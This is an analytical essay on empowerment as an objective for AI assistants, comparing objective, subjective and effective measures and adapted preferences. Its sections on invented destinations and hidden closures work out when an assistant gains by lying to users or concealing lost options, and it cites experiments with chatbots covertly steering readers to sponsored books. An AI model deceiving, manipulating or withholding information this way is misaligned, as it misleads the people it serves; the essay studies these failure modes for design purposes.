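Suppose the coast road is closed but posters for the coast are still up. A person thinks of the coast on 20% of days and, unprompted, of the city on 5%. Thinking of the coast always reminds them of the city, so they think of the city on 24% of days in total. If someone takes down the posters because nobody can get to the coast, the person thinks of the city on only 5% of days. Channel capacity stays at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the same three places remain within reach. An assistant that removes closed options from its menus could therefore make people think less often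 about options that are still open.

### Sensing an outcome, expecting it and thinking of it

A person might fail to make use of the coast because they would not recognise it on arrival, because they don't believe the bus goes there, or because the idea never occurs to them. An empowerment objective may include one of these reasons and leave out the others, which is easy to miss when a word like "awareness" covers all three.

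The original measure counts control only if the agent can also sense it, as the introduction *Empowerment* stresses. If the person sleeps through every coach trip and can't tell afterwards whether they were at the coast or in the city, they can distinguish only three results of their four actions, so their empowerment is 1.58 bits instead of 2.

The empowerment calculation does not account for false beliefs or forgetting. Someone who wrongly thinks the bus company has cancelled the coast service still has 2 bits, because the bus would take them there. The same is true of someone who could say, if asked, that the coast bus leaves at nine, but never thinks of it when deciding what to do on Saturday.

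The question "Could you get to the coast by bus?" tests whether a person believes the trip is possible, but it also reminds them of the coast, so it can hide the fact that they had stopped thinking about it. Interface design matters for a similar reason. A printed list of destinations reminds people of the coast, whereas with an empty chat box they have to remember it themselves. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) predicts that, because chat requires this recall, people will spend longer searching by chat than with filters.

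Knowledge of the present situation does affect the original measure. Suppose the buses to the coast and the city swap bays at random each morning. A person who can read the departure board has 2 bits of empowerment. For someone who can't, either bay offers an even chance of the coast or the city, so the two actions are interchangeable and empowerment is 1.58 bits. *Empowerment* gives the general result that, on average, an agent that can tell more about the current state of the world has at least as much empowerment as one that can tell less. But even the person who can't read the board has accurate beliefs about the odds. Including mistaken beliefs requires a different calculation.

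### Empowerment computed from beliefs

Subjective empowerment uses the same formula as channel capacity but replaces the true probability of each outcome with the probability the agent believes it has. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities. The idea has a psychological motive, since a person who wrongly believes that nothing they do matters may be as stuck as one who is right. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) connects empowerment with Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which concerns situations where a person's actions *seem* to have random results or none.

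Wilson and colleagues illustrate the measure with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. At each of two steps, the agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, which shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. Going into either arm traps the agent, so it will only ever observe what it finds there. The score covers one step ahead.

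| Where the agent is | What it expects from its three actions | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right each give cheese or shock with equal chances; the cue shows an arrow | 1 bit |
| Trapped in an arm | The same observation again, whatever it does | 0 bits |
| At the cue, having seen the arrow | Cheese, shock or the arrow, each from a different action | 1.58 bits |

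At the start, left and right are interchangeable as far as the agent can tell, so it effectively has two options, and after seeing the arrow it has three. The maze has not changed, so the gain of 0.58 bits comes entirely from what the agent has learned.

The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true odds, so the simulation doesn't show what happens to an agent that is misled. The agent knows the odds but not where the cheese is. An observer who had seen someone place the cheese would expect three different results from the start, and would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.58 bits both before and after the visit to the cue. Like this observer, an assistant often knows more than the person it is helping. If it calculates the person's empowerment from its own information, it will find no gain from sharing that information.

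Wilson and colleagues also distinguish an agent's potential empowerment, which assumes it is free to choose any action, from its actual empowerment, after its preferences have limited what it will do. The table shows potential empowerment. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always 0 bits, even though all its beliefs are true. They borrow an example from football, in which a player with the ball could send it anywhere but, in front of an open goal, will only shoot.

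Actual empowerment therefore behaves much like effective empowerment and also can't distinguish case 2 from case 3. Subjective empowerment can help with case 2 only in its potential form, which doesn't take preferences into account.

### Scoring the four cases again

Suppose the person's beliefs match their awareness. They know about the closures in cases 1 and 4, and in case 2 they do not include a place that never comes to mind among the things they believe they could do.

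| Situation | Objective empowerment | Effective empowerment | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: routes closed, and the person stopped wanting to go | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Case 2: routes open, but the person no longer thinks of them | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Case 3: routes open, and the person considers them and declines | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Case 4: the person closed the routes on purpose | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

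Subjective empowerment falls when the person forgets the coast and the city, but not when they consider both and decline. None of the measures in the earlier sections separates cases 2 and 3 using only where the person goes and what is open. Comparing the objective and subjective scores identifies case 2, the only one of the four cases where they differ.

The score depends heavily on how the assistant learns what the person believes. If it asks about each place in turn, someone in case 2 will say they can reach all four and will score 2 bits. If it infers beliefs from trips, it will record 1 bit in both case 2 and case 3. To get the scores in the table, it would need evidence of which places come to mind without prompting, perhaps by asking the person, before it suggests any places, to list where they could go.

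A belief-based score is also slow to register the loss of an option, because it changes only when the person hears the news.

| What happens | Objective empowerment | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All four places are open, and the person knows it | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A landslide closes two routes, but the person hasn't heard | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The person hears about the closure | 1 bit | 1 bit |
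| The routes reopen, but the person hasn't heard | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The person hears that the routes are open | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Someone who has lost interest in the coast may take years to hear about a landslide there. If they had forgotten the coast and the city before the routes closed, the attention filter implies that their subjective empowerment would be 1 bit both before and after the closure. The subjective score can therefore detect that someone has forgotten an option, but not that the option has since disappeared.

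### An assistant that invents destinations

False beliefs can raise a score based on beliefs. Suppose an assistant convinces the person that ferries run from the harbour to four islands, none of which exists. The person now believes that they can reach eight places, so their subjective empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Their objective empowerment is still 2 bits. Inventing islands is also a good deal cheaper than clearing a road. (Heitzig and Potham's objective can create the opposite incentive, to make people overlook routes that are open.)

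One reply is that an assistant that lies will lose its influence. A person who turns up for a ferry that doesn't exist will stop believing the assistant, which can then no longer raise their subjective empowerment score even by telling the truth. Over a long enough relationship, an assistant that maximises this score might therefore do best by sticking to claims that the person can check.

A small calculation shows when this works. An honest assistant reminds the person about the coast and the city every week, which keeps them at 2 bits. A dishonest one adds the four islands and keeps them at 3 bits until they try to visit one. After that they ignore the assistant for good, forget the coast and the city, and stay at 1 bit. Let *q* be the chance of finding out on any one day, and let γ be the assistant's daily discount factor. Lying gives the higher discounted total whenever

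$$q < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the assistant does better by lying if the person would take more than 99 days on average to find out. Someone who chose evenly among the eight places would go looking for an island within about two days, so the assistant would do better to tell the truth. Someone who went looking on one day in a thousand would take about a thousand days, so lying would be better. A higher discount factor would raise the 99-day threshold, but at any value below 1 the assistant does better by lying if nobody ever checks.

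The threat of lost trust therefore deters the assistant only from inventing places the person wants to visit. The assistant could still invent places that don't interest the person, or discourage them from going to the places it invents.

The same problem applies to real losses. When the landslide closes the routes to the coast and the city, telling the person would lower their subjective empowerment from 2 bits to 1. The assistant gains little by hiding the closure if the person still likes the coast, because they will soon discover it. But if they have lost interest, they may never find out, and the score can stay at 2 bits indefinitely. An assistant with this objective therefore gains most by concealing the lost options that people no longer want.

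### What each assistant would tell the person

Suppose one assistant maximises a person's objective empowerment, which it calculates from its own knowledge of the roads and buses. A second assistant maximises the person's subjective empowerment, and the person is unlikely to catch it lying.

| Situation | The assistant maximising objective empowerment | The assistant maximising subjective empowerment |
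|---|---|---|
| The coast is open, but the person has forgotten it | Has no reason to mention it | Reminds them |
| The person has considered the coast and declined | Has no reason to mention it | Has no reason to mention it |
| The coast road has closed, and the person hasn't heard | Clears the road if it can, without needing to mention it | Keeps quiet and leaves the road blocked |
| The coast road has reopened, and the person hasn't heard | Has no reason to mention it | Tells them |
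| The person gave up their travel pass on purpose | Returns the pass, without needing to mention it | Tells them they can travel again, whether or not it is true |

The objective version gives the assistant no reason to lie or to inform anyone. The assistant would clear the coast road and leave the person to find out by chance.

In this simple example, one could count only the places that are both open and in the person's mind. The score would be 1, 1, 2 and 1 bits in the four cases. Inventing islands would add nothing, and neither would hiding a closure. To restore the coast to someone who had lost it, the assistant would have to clear the road and also tell them. (Heitzig and Potham's measure already works this way when a person wants to go somewhere and doesn't know the route, but not when they have forgotten the place.)

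The combined count still misses a closure if the person had already forgotten the place, because it leaves out forgotten places. The count also becomes much harder to define when outcomes are uncertain and beliefs are only partly wrong. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure what an agent can actually do, given both its mistaken beliefs and its preferences. They call this true empowerment and say they lack a working definition of it.

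### What AI assistants leave out

In Case 2, an assistant keeps suggesting the same few places. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in product recommendations. They asked six commercial language models, with web search turned off, to recommend brands in five categories, including cordless drills and cat food. They repeated each question many times and compared the answers with a list of competing brands drawn mostly from market data.

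When a question named only the category, the models left out many established brands. Describing what the buyer needed changed which brands came up, and some of the missing brands appeared once the question included a distinctive cue. The audit involved no shoppers, but its results suggest how a forgotten option could stay forgotten. If an assistant suggests the coast only when someone mentions the sea, it will not suggest the coast to a person who has stopped thinking about the sea.

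A shortlist can also do harm without leaving out the best option. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a market with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality, again without participants. Without AI, a shopping platform shows the high- and low-quality products. An AI assistant shows each buyer the two products that would suit them best. Buyers give too much weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out in the pair they are comparing.

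Some buyers who chose the high-quality product over the low-quality one now see it beside the middle one, where its extra cost looks large for a small gain in quality. They switch, and the quality they give up is worth more to them than the money they save. These buyers end up worse off even though the product they used to buy is still on their list and has become cheaper. They consider two products in both situations, so a measure that counts options in mind would not change. (Buyers as a whole can still gain in this model.)

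### What people look at after asking an assistant

Evidence from real shoppers is more mixed. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the company Scrunch AI, used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with AI assistants. They looked at what people did in the 24 hours after an assistant named a specific product at one of twenty large online retailers. The main analysis covered July to October 2026 and included only shoppers who had not visited the store in the previous week.

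On days when these shoppers opened a product page at the store, 44% viewed a product from their own assistant's answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer that somebody else had received, the figure was 1.5%. Of all answers, including those that led to no visit, 2.07% were followed by a view of the named product, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks. An earlier five-month period gave similar results. Shoppers had mentioned only 8% of these products earlier in the conversation, so the assistant seems to have led them to consider most of the products.

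Shoppers viewed two or more products in 31.4% of visits after an answer from the assistant, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. The share of visits in which they viewed at least two products the assistant had *not* named did not detectably change. At this stage, the assistants seem to have added to what people considered without taking much away.

This study is observational, and some shoppers may already have had a product in mind, although their page views did not rise around similarly busy moments without an answer. The data also can't show which stores a shopper would have visited if the assistant had named a different one. The browsing record does not capture options that drop out before the person reaches any store. Iannelli and Ai do not report the panel's size because they consider it commercially sensitive.

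### An experiment on steering

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two randomized experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant picked one book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

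| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection of sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column averages, across participants, the share of the books each one identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

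Every condition used the same catalogue, so a count of the available books would not distinguish them. Participants' choices changed a great deal, but only when the chatbot argued for the sponsored books. Listing those books first made no significant difference compared with search. Salvi and colleagues did not record which books people considered, so the persuaded participants may have overlooked the alternatives, as in case 2, or compared several books and come to prefer the sponsored one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant can redirect a choice than that it can shrink a consideration set.

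The experiment by Salvi and colleagues also bears on the idea that lost trust would keep an assistant honest. Only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 14.6% did when it hid its intentions. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for a dollar. They then learned which books were sponsored and decided again. The share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, from roughly a third. But each participant used the system only once, and the researchers didn't test whether they would have believed its next recommendation.

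## Which outcomes are counted and how much each counts

All the scores so far count four outcomes: the library, the market, the coast and the city. The market could also be counted as three outcomes, because a person might end up at the fish stall, the fruit stall or the flower stall. How an assistant counts the stalls affects every measure and can completely hide the closure of two routes.

Suppose a person can reach a library, a market, the coast and the city. An assistant counts each place as one outcome and calculates the person's empowerment as 2 bits. The routes to the coast and the city then close, but the assistant has meanwhile learned to tell the market's three stalls apart. It now counts the library and each stall as separate outcomes, so it gets 2 bits again and records no loss. If it still counted the market as one outcome, it would get 1 bit and detect the loss.

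| Outcomes the assistant treats as different | Before the closure | After the closure | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four places | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four places before, separate stalls after | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Three separate stalls throughout | 2.58 bits | 2 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Thirty separate stalls throughout | 5.04 bits | 4.95 bits | 0.09 bits |
| The library, or anywhere else | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

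A fixed description of outcomes rules out the second row. The description must also distinguish the lost places from the remaining ones, or the last row applies. Even then, the size of the loss depends on how finely the description divides the remaining outcomes. When two outcomes disappear and *n* remain, empowerment falls by log₂(1 + 2/*n*) bits, so an assistant that distinguishes thirty stalls gains very little by clearing the coast road.

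Measures based on behaviour also change. If the person goes to the library half the time and splits the other half equally between the three stalls, their effective empowerment is 1.79 bits instead of 1.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the equivalent problem for goals. Their measure gives every possible goal the same weight, so a list with many variants of one goal and a single version of another distorts the score, as do goals that are much broader than the rest. One remedy they consider is to make every state a possible goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. If every step has a certain outcome and discounting is negligible, a person's power then depends on the states they can go to next:

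$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \sum_{s'} 2^{I(s')}.$$

With the four places as end points, someone at home has 2.32 bits before the closure and 1.58 after it, a loss of 0.74 bits. If the market leads on to three stalls, the figures are 3 and 2.58 bits, a loss of 0.42 bits. The remedy removes the list of goals, but the score still depends on how finely the assistant's model of the world divides the market.

Unrelated distinctions can raise the score faster than extra stalls. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires power to add up across independent parts of the world when goals combine those parts. Suppose the person has a lamp at home they can set to red or green, and "at the library with the lamp red" counts as a goal. After the routes close, two places and two colours still give four combinations, so the lamp offsets the loss of the coast and the city in the score. Channel capacity gives the same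 result if the lamp's colour is part of the state.

### Descriptions that adapt along with the person

In the grid of movable blocks, the designers counted every square as a separate position. This description doesn't change when the person's habits do, so if they stop going to one corner, it remains a separate outcome, and walling it off still lowers their channel capacity. But designers can write such a description only for a world whose states they can list in advance, and they may leave out whatever made the corner worth visiting.

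*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also used images of a kitchen, which don't come with a list of outcomes. Its neural networks learn to distinguish between later states in recordings of the person and the assistant. If the coast and the city never appear in the recordings, the training doesn't require the networks to represent them differently from each other or from the market.

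A model may also fail to detect the loss of a place that the person rarely visits. Suppose the person makes 49% of their trips to the library, 49% to the market's three stalls in equal shares, and 1% each to the coast and the city. The model has room for only five categories, and it learns the grouping that loses the least information about these trips. It merges the coast with the city, which loses an average of 0.02 bits per trip, because merging two stalls would lose 0.33. If the city line then closes, the person can still reach the "coast or city" category by going to the coast, so their channel capacity stays at 2.32 bits.

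With room for only four categories, the best grouping puts the coast with one stall and the city with another. Channel capacity is then 2 bits when every route is open and 2 bits after both have closed. This reproduces the vanishing loss without any change in the description. (Real networks produce lists of numbers, not a fixed set of categories, so the example illustrates the direction of the pressure and not its size.)

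For effective empowerment, a learned description makes little difference to places the person has abandoned, because those places already add nothing to the score. It does more harm to channel capacity and individual power, which would otherwise detect the closure. An assistant could learn its description before the person's habits narrow and then keep it fixed, but an assistant that arrives a year after the landslide has no earlier recordings to learn from.

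The assistant may also influence what it observes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the assistant share one description of the state, and warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its reward. For example, an assistant that chose where to point its cameras could point them all at the stalls.

Using data about many people to choose the set of possible goals would keep the set from depending on one person's habits. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about situations and human goals in general. Going to the coast would then stay in the set for someone who hasn't thought about it in years, because many other people want to go there.

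This fails when a whole population has adapted. A review of Sen's *Rationality and Freedom* in The New York Review of Books describes the Indian states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, where life expectancy was very low but people reported remarkably little illness. According to the review, as health care improves, people begin to notice minor illnesses they would otherwise have ignored. Goals based on what people in those states said they wanted might therefore leave out treatment for such illnesses. Data from places with better health care would help, but if nobody anywhere has had an option for generations, there may be no comparable data.

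Goals drawn from population data can also be more detailed in some areas than in others. People write a great deal about shopping, so a model trained on their writing may distinguish dozens of shopping goals but only one or two that involve the sea. Heitzig and Potham list both the level of detail and the choice of goals as possible points of failure.

### Counting options equally

Economists who study freedom of choice compare menus, the sets of options from which a person can choose, and they have asked whether every option should count the same. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions:

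1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking consistent with all three assumptions is the one based on the number of options. For example, suppose one menu has the library and the coast, and another has the fish stall and the fruit stall. By the first assumption, the library alone ties with the fish stall alone. Adding the coast to both gives a tie between "library, coast" and "fish stall, coast". The coast alone also ties with the fruit stall alone, and adding the fish stall to both gives a tie between "fish stall, coast" and "fish stall, fruit stall". The two original menus therefore offer equal freedom.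 The same swapping works for menus of any size.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, worked out which assumption matters most by weakening the others. If we assume only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the ranking either counts options or treats all menus as equal. If the third assumption covers only adding options, the ranking may also count options up to some number and then stop. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, because the first assumption treats all single options alike.

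When outcomes are certain, channel capacity also ranks menus by counting their outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom plays the same role as the first assumption. The market-stall problem therefore comes from treating outcomes alike, and a better estimation method would not remove it.

Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's work, one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one, but counting ranks the two menus as equal. Pattanaik and Xu also had reservations about counting, which they called a naive principle.

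### Weighting options by the person's preferences

An obvious correction is to judge a menu by its best option, according to the person's own preferences. Foster measures an option's quality by how many of all the options, available or not, it beats or ties with. Suppose the person originally ranks the coast first, followed by the city, the library and the market. After the routes close, their preferences adapt until they rank the library first, followed by the market, the coast and the city.

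| | Places within reach | Quality of the best place within reach | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four places are open | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The coast and the city close | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The person's preferences adapt | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The quality score falls when the routes close and recovers completely once the person prefers the library, even though both routes are still closed. It would not have fallen if the person had preferred the library from the beginning.

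Averaging the number of options with the quality of the best one still counts half the loss of an unwanted option, but adding the same option to two menus can then reverse their ranking. In Foster's example, one menu has three options and a best quality of 7, for an average of 5, and another has four options and a best quality of 5, for an average of 4.5. Adding an option of quality 8 to both raises the averages to 6 and 6.5, so the second menu now ranks higher. A related approach, suggested by Sen, supplements freedom of choice with preferences. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves that the combined ranking is transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C) only if the person's preferences already favour the menus that offer more freedom.

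Equal counting and preference weighting are the two extremes of Foster's approach, which starts with a list of preferences the person might have. An option counts as effectively available if, for every preference on the list, the menu contains something at least as good. The score is the number of effectively available options. If the list includes every possible preference, the score is the size of the menu, and if it includes only one, the score depends only on the menu's best option.

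Between these extremes, adding one preference to the list can be enough to detect the closure. Suppose only the library and the market are open. If the list contains only the person's adapted preference, all four places still count as effectively available, because the library is at least as good as any of them. Adding the person's original preference reduces the number to two, because the coast and the city are both better than either open place according to that preference. An assistant that remembered the original preference could therefore record the loss, unless the person had lost interest before it began observing them.

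The method can also handle the stalls. Foster ranks one menu at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference on the list. If every preference ranks the three stalls equally, one stall offers as much freedom as three, and opening more stalls can't make up for losing the coast. But this comparison may give no answer when preferences disagree. If one preference favours the coast and another the city, the comparison doesn't settle whether an assistant should reopen the coast road or the city line. Counting the effectively available options always gives an answer, but that answer again depends on how finely the description divides the options.

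### What a reasonable person might want

Foster's method leaves open which preferences belong on the list. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) proposes the preferences that a reasonable person might have. *More on Preference and Freedom* (Romero-Medina, 1998) traces the idea to Jones and Sugden, who argued in 1982 that a choice between two options adds little if every reasonable person would be indifferent between them. According to Romero-Medina, Pattanaik and Xu meant a reasonable person in the agent's situation, regardless of the agent's own present or future preferences.

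Romero-Medina's rule excludes options that nobody would choose. Romero-Medina gives the example of a person who has to read a book and is offered only a telephone directory. If all options count equally, this person is as free as someone offered only a book that a reasonable person might choose. The rule avoids this result by not counting the directory.

The two proposals differ over which options the reasonable person chooses from. Suppose one prisoner can choose among three methods of execution and another between two. Pattanaik and Xu ask what a reasonable person might choose from each menu. Since a reasonable person might pick any of the methods, the first prisoner counts as having more freedom. Romero-Medina asks what a reasonable person would choose if everything were available, including life in prison. No reasonable person would then choose execution, so both menus score zero.

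Romero-Medina's version can fail to count real losses. If all reasonable people think only free newspapers are worth reading, a country with twenty censored newspapers scores the same as a country with one. Romero-Medina suggests breaking such ties by removing everyone's first choice and comparing the menus again, which would let the censored newspapers count.

Neither rule solves the problem of the stalls, because both count every option that some reasonable person might choose, including options tied for first place. If a reasonable person would happily buy from any of the three stalls, all three count. Jones and Sugden's remark about indifference supports merging the stalls, but applying it requires a comparison like Foster's rather than a simple count.

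The greater difficulty for adapted preferences is deciding who is reasonable. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate whose first choice is civil engineering. Her society has removed that option because it considers the job inappropriate for women, and she becomes a teacher. A measure that used her society's idea of what a reasonable woman might want would not count engineering, so it would record no loss. Romero-Medina accepts that the results depend on which preferences people can conceive of as reasonable. Designers could instead ask what reasonable people would want if every option had always been open to them, but they would have little direct evidence.

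An assistant that uses this standard is still goal-agnostic, but unlike one that maximises channel capacity, it relies on a judgement about what anybody could sensibly want.

### A list of central capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health, affiliation with other people, and play. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) draws on Nussbaum and Sen to model mathematically what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. The model's outcomes are functionings, the things a person may have reason to value doing or being. It includes only those relevant to some plausible life plan.

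The functionings a person can achieve depend on their resources, their own characteristics, their society, and how they use what they have. A two-storey house, for example, provides safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but perhaps not for an older person who can no longer manage the stairs. A description based on functionings would record that loss, while one based on property would not. The description based on functionings would also count the three stalls as one outcome if all they offered was a way to buy food.

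London and Heidari hold that people are entitled to function above a threshold in each of several areas of life, and that these areas should not all be measured on one scale. If the coast is the person's only opportunity for play, closing the road puts them below the threshold for play, and no number of market stalls can make up for it. This is true even if they no longer want to go. But if there is also a lake within reach, the person may stay above the threshold, in which case closing the coast road does not count as a loss. Thresholds are therefore better at detecting serious deprivation than at detecting every lost option.

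Someone also has to choose which outcomes to count. Crocker (2008), in *Critique of Alternatives*, describes how Nussbaum relies on "cooperative critical discourse" and Sen on "public discussion" to settle what is valuable in itself. People with adapted preferences take part in these discussions too. They may hear arguments from people who still have the option they lost, which a tally of existing wants would not provide, but this is not guaranteed.

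Thresholds alone can be goal-agnostic because they apply regardless of what the person wants. London and Heidari's full standard for assistance is not goal-agnostic, since it also requires the system to help people advance the plans that matter to them. They don't intend for a computer to apply their model automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to using it that way. Heitzig and Potham chose to work with possible goals partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, and because applying one would require an assistant to have a deep understanding of what situations mean to people. For instance, it would have to recognize that a day at the coast can be play and that a third market stall usually adds nothing new.

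## Telling a hidden constraint from a free choice

The main risk of maximising empowerment may be that an assistant gets in the way of goals that limit a person's ability to pursue other goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of parents of a small child, who have far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximises empowerment might therefore hinder a couple who want a family.

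Suppose the couple could choose among sixteen destinations before they had the child and four afterwards. If the assistant counts only destinations, their empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2, just as it would if an airline dropped twelve routes. A child also brings new choices, and an assistant that counted those might record a gain. But its support for the couple would then depend on how finely its model of the world divides schools and playgrounds compared with beaches.

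An objective can therefore detect a loss of options correctly and still give the assistant a bad reason to act.

### Goals that use up options

Du and colleagues' lunar landing copilot hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground. They also mention a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by giving up room to manoeuvre, and they do not claim that empowerment alone can handle every assistance task.

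A longer horizon solves some of these cases. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper stopped blocking the dead-end corridor once it looked further ahead. Someone who spends an hour in a tunnel has all their other options back by the evening, so a helper that looks a day ahead has little reason to stop them. But if options are lost permanently, a longer horizon makes the problem worse, because the assistant counts more of the years in which the parents can't leave for the coast on short notice.

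In an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued for long horizons on more general grounds. Whatever people want in the long run, they are more likely to get it if they are healthy, well informed, rich and influential. An assistant that plans far enough ahead could pursue these things for people without a detailed model of their values. In slightly simplified notation, Cannell's claim is

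$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

$w_t$ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V* is how much the person values it, *P* is how much power it gives them, and *f* picks the best plan. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and the best plan for gaining power approaches the best plan for the person's own values. Cannell claims this holds for a wide class of values but concedes that it fails for someone who wants to stop living.

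Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that such an assistant would oppose people spending their power on the things they want it for, and would do best by persuading or altering them to want power for its own sake. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving power over spending it, and suggested using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also argued that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, a tourist who pays for a deep-sea submarine trip gains a story to tell friends.

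Cannell thought that a very capable AI would find it easier to make a person rich than to rewrite them into someone who is good at getting rich. It would also have to keep them the same person, because it can't calculate someone's future empowerment without being able to identify that person in the future. A critic replied that this only limits how much the AI can change someone, and that it would still prefer the most powerful version that counts as the same person.

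Separating the short term from the long term doesn't help the couple. Raising a child is one of the longest commitments people make, so wanting one is not a passing impulse that conflicts with their long-term interests. It also narrows their options over exactly the period for which Cannell would rely on empowerment. Using learned values for the short term brings back the problem of adapted preferences for that period.

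The idea of conversion can describe imposed losses as well as chosen ones, so an assistant would still need some way to decide which losses to leave alone. Another commenter's example was an environmentalist who agrees to be tied to a tree by fellow protesters, which could be described as converting freedom of movement into political influence. The landslide could also be described as converting trips to the coast into greater familiarity with the library.

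### What makes an adapted preference suspect

In *Sour grapes*, Elster contrasted adaptation with character planning, in which a person knows the limits of their options and deliberately shapes their wants to fit. For example, someone might hear about the landslide, decide not to spend the year pining for the sea, and take up reading. They would get the same scores as the person in case 1, whose tastes changed without any such decision.

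Colburn finds three versions of this contrast in Elster's work and argues that each one fails:

1. Adaptation is purely causal, whereas people engineer planned changes consciously. But unless planning escapes the ordinary causes of human behaviour, it is causal too.
2. Adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But people rarely set out to become hungry or sleepy, and that hardly makes their desire for food or sleep suspect.
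3. Drives shape adapted preferences, whereas people's preferences about their own preferences shape planned ones. But the higher-level preference may be the suspect one. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes that she didn't have such disobedient wants. Her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more her own than her wish to be obedient.

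Colburn's solution is that adaptation involves covert influence, since the person cannot be aware of what explains their preference. This undermines their autonomy because they have not decided on the preference for themselves. The person who took up reading can fully explain why they did, including the landslide's role, but the person in case 1 could hardly say "I dislike the coast because I can't get there" and still dislike it in quite the same way.

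Other standards pay less attention to how a preference arose. One is whether the preference leads someone to accept a life without something people need to flourish, such as health or company. By this standard, someone who has lost their only route to a hospital needs help even if they are content, while someone who has lost access to one of three similar beaches may not.

Another standard is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. If they do, others may have no good reason to override it, even if the preference is an adaptation to limited options. Such adaptation can be rational, and most people's tastes in food and work depend partly on what was available to them. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse foolish wants after a moment's thought, but hardly any preference would pass if they first had to know everything about the alternatives.

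Empowerment, effective empowerment and subjective empowerment are all calculated without information about why a person's preference changed, whether the person knows why, or whether they would endorse the new preference. Someone could include what a lost option contributed to a flourishing life in a list of central capabilities, but they would have to write that list themselves.

### What comparing the scores can settle

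The table sets the earlier scores for the four cases, in bits, beside a piece of information that none of the three measures uses.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Subjective empowerment | Who closed the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: routes closed, and the person stopped wanting to go | 1 | 1 | 1 | A landslide and a bus company |
| Case 2: routes open, but the person no longer thinks of them | 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
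| Case 3: routes open, and the person considers them and declines | 2 | 1 | 2 | Nobody |
| Case 4: the person closed the routes on purpose | 1 | 1 | 1 | The person |

Together the scores separate case 2 from case 3, but cases 1 and 4 match in every score, and individual power is also 1 bit in both. In both, the same roads are open, and the person makes the same trips and has the same beliefs about where they can go. Any formula that uses only this information must give both cases the same result.

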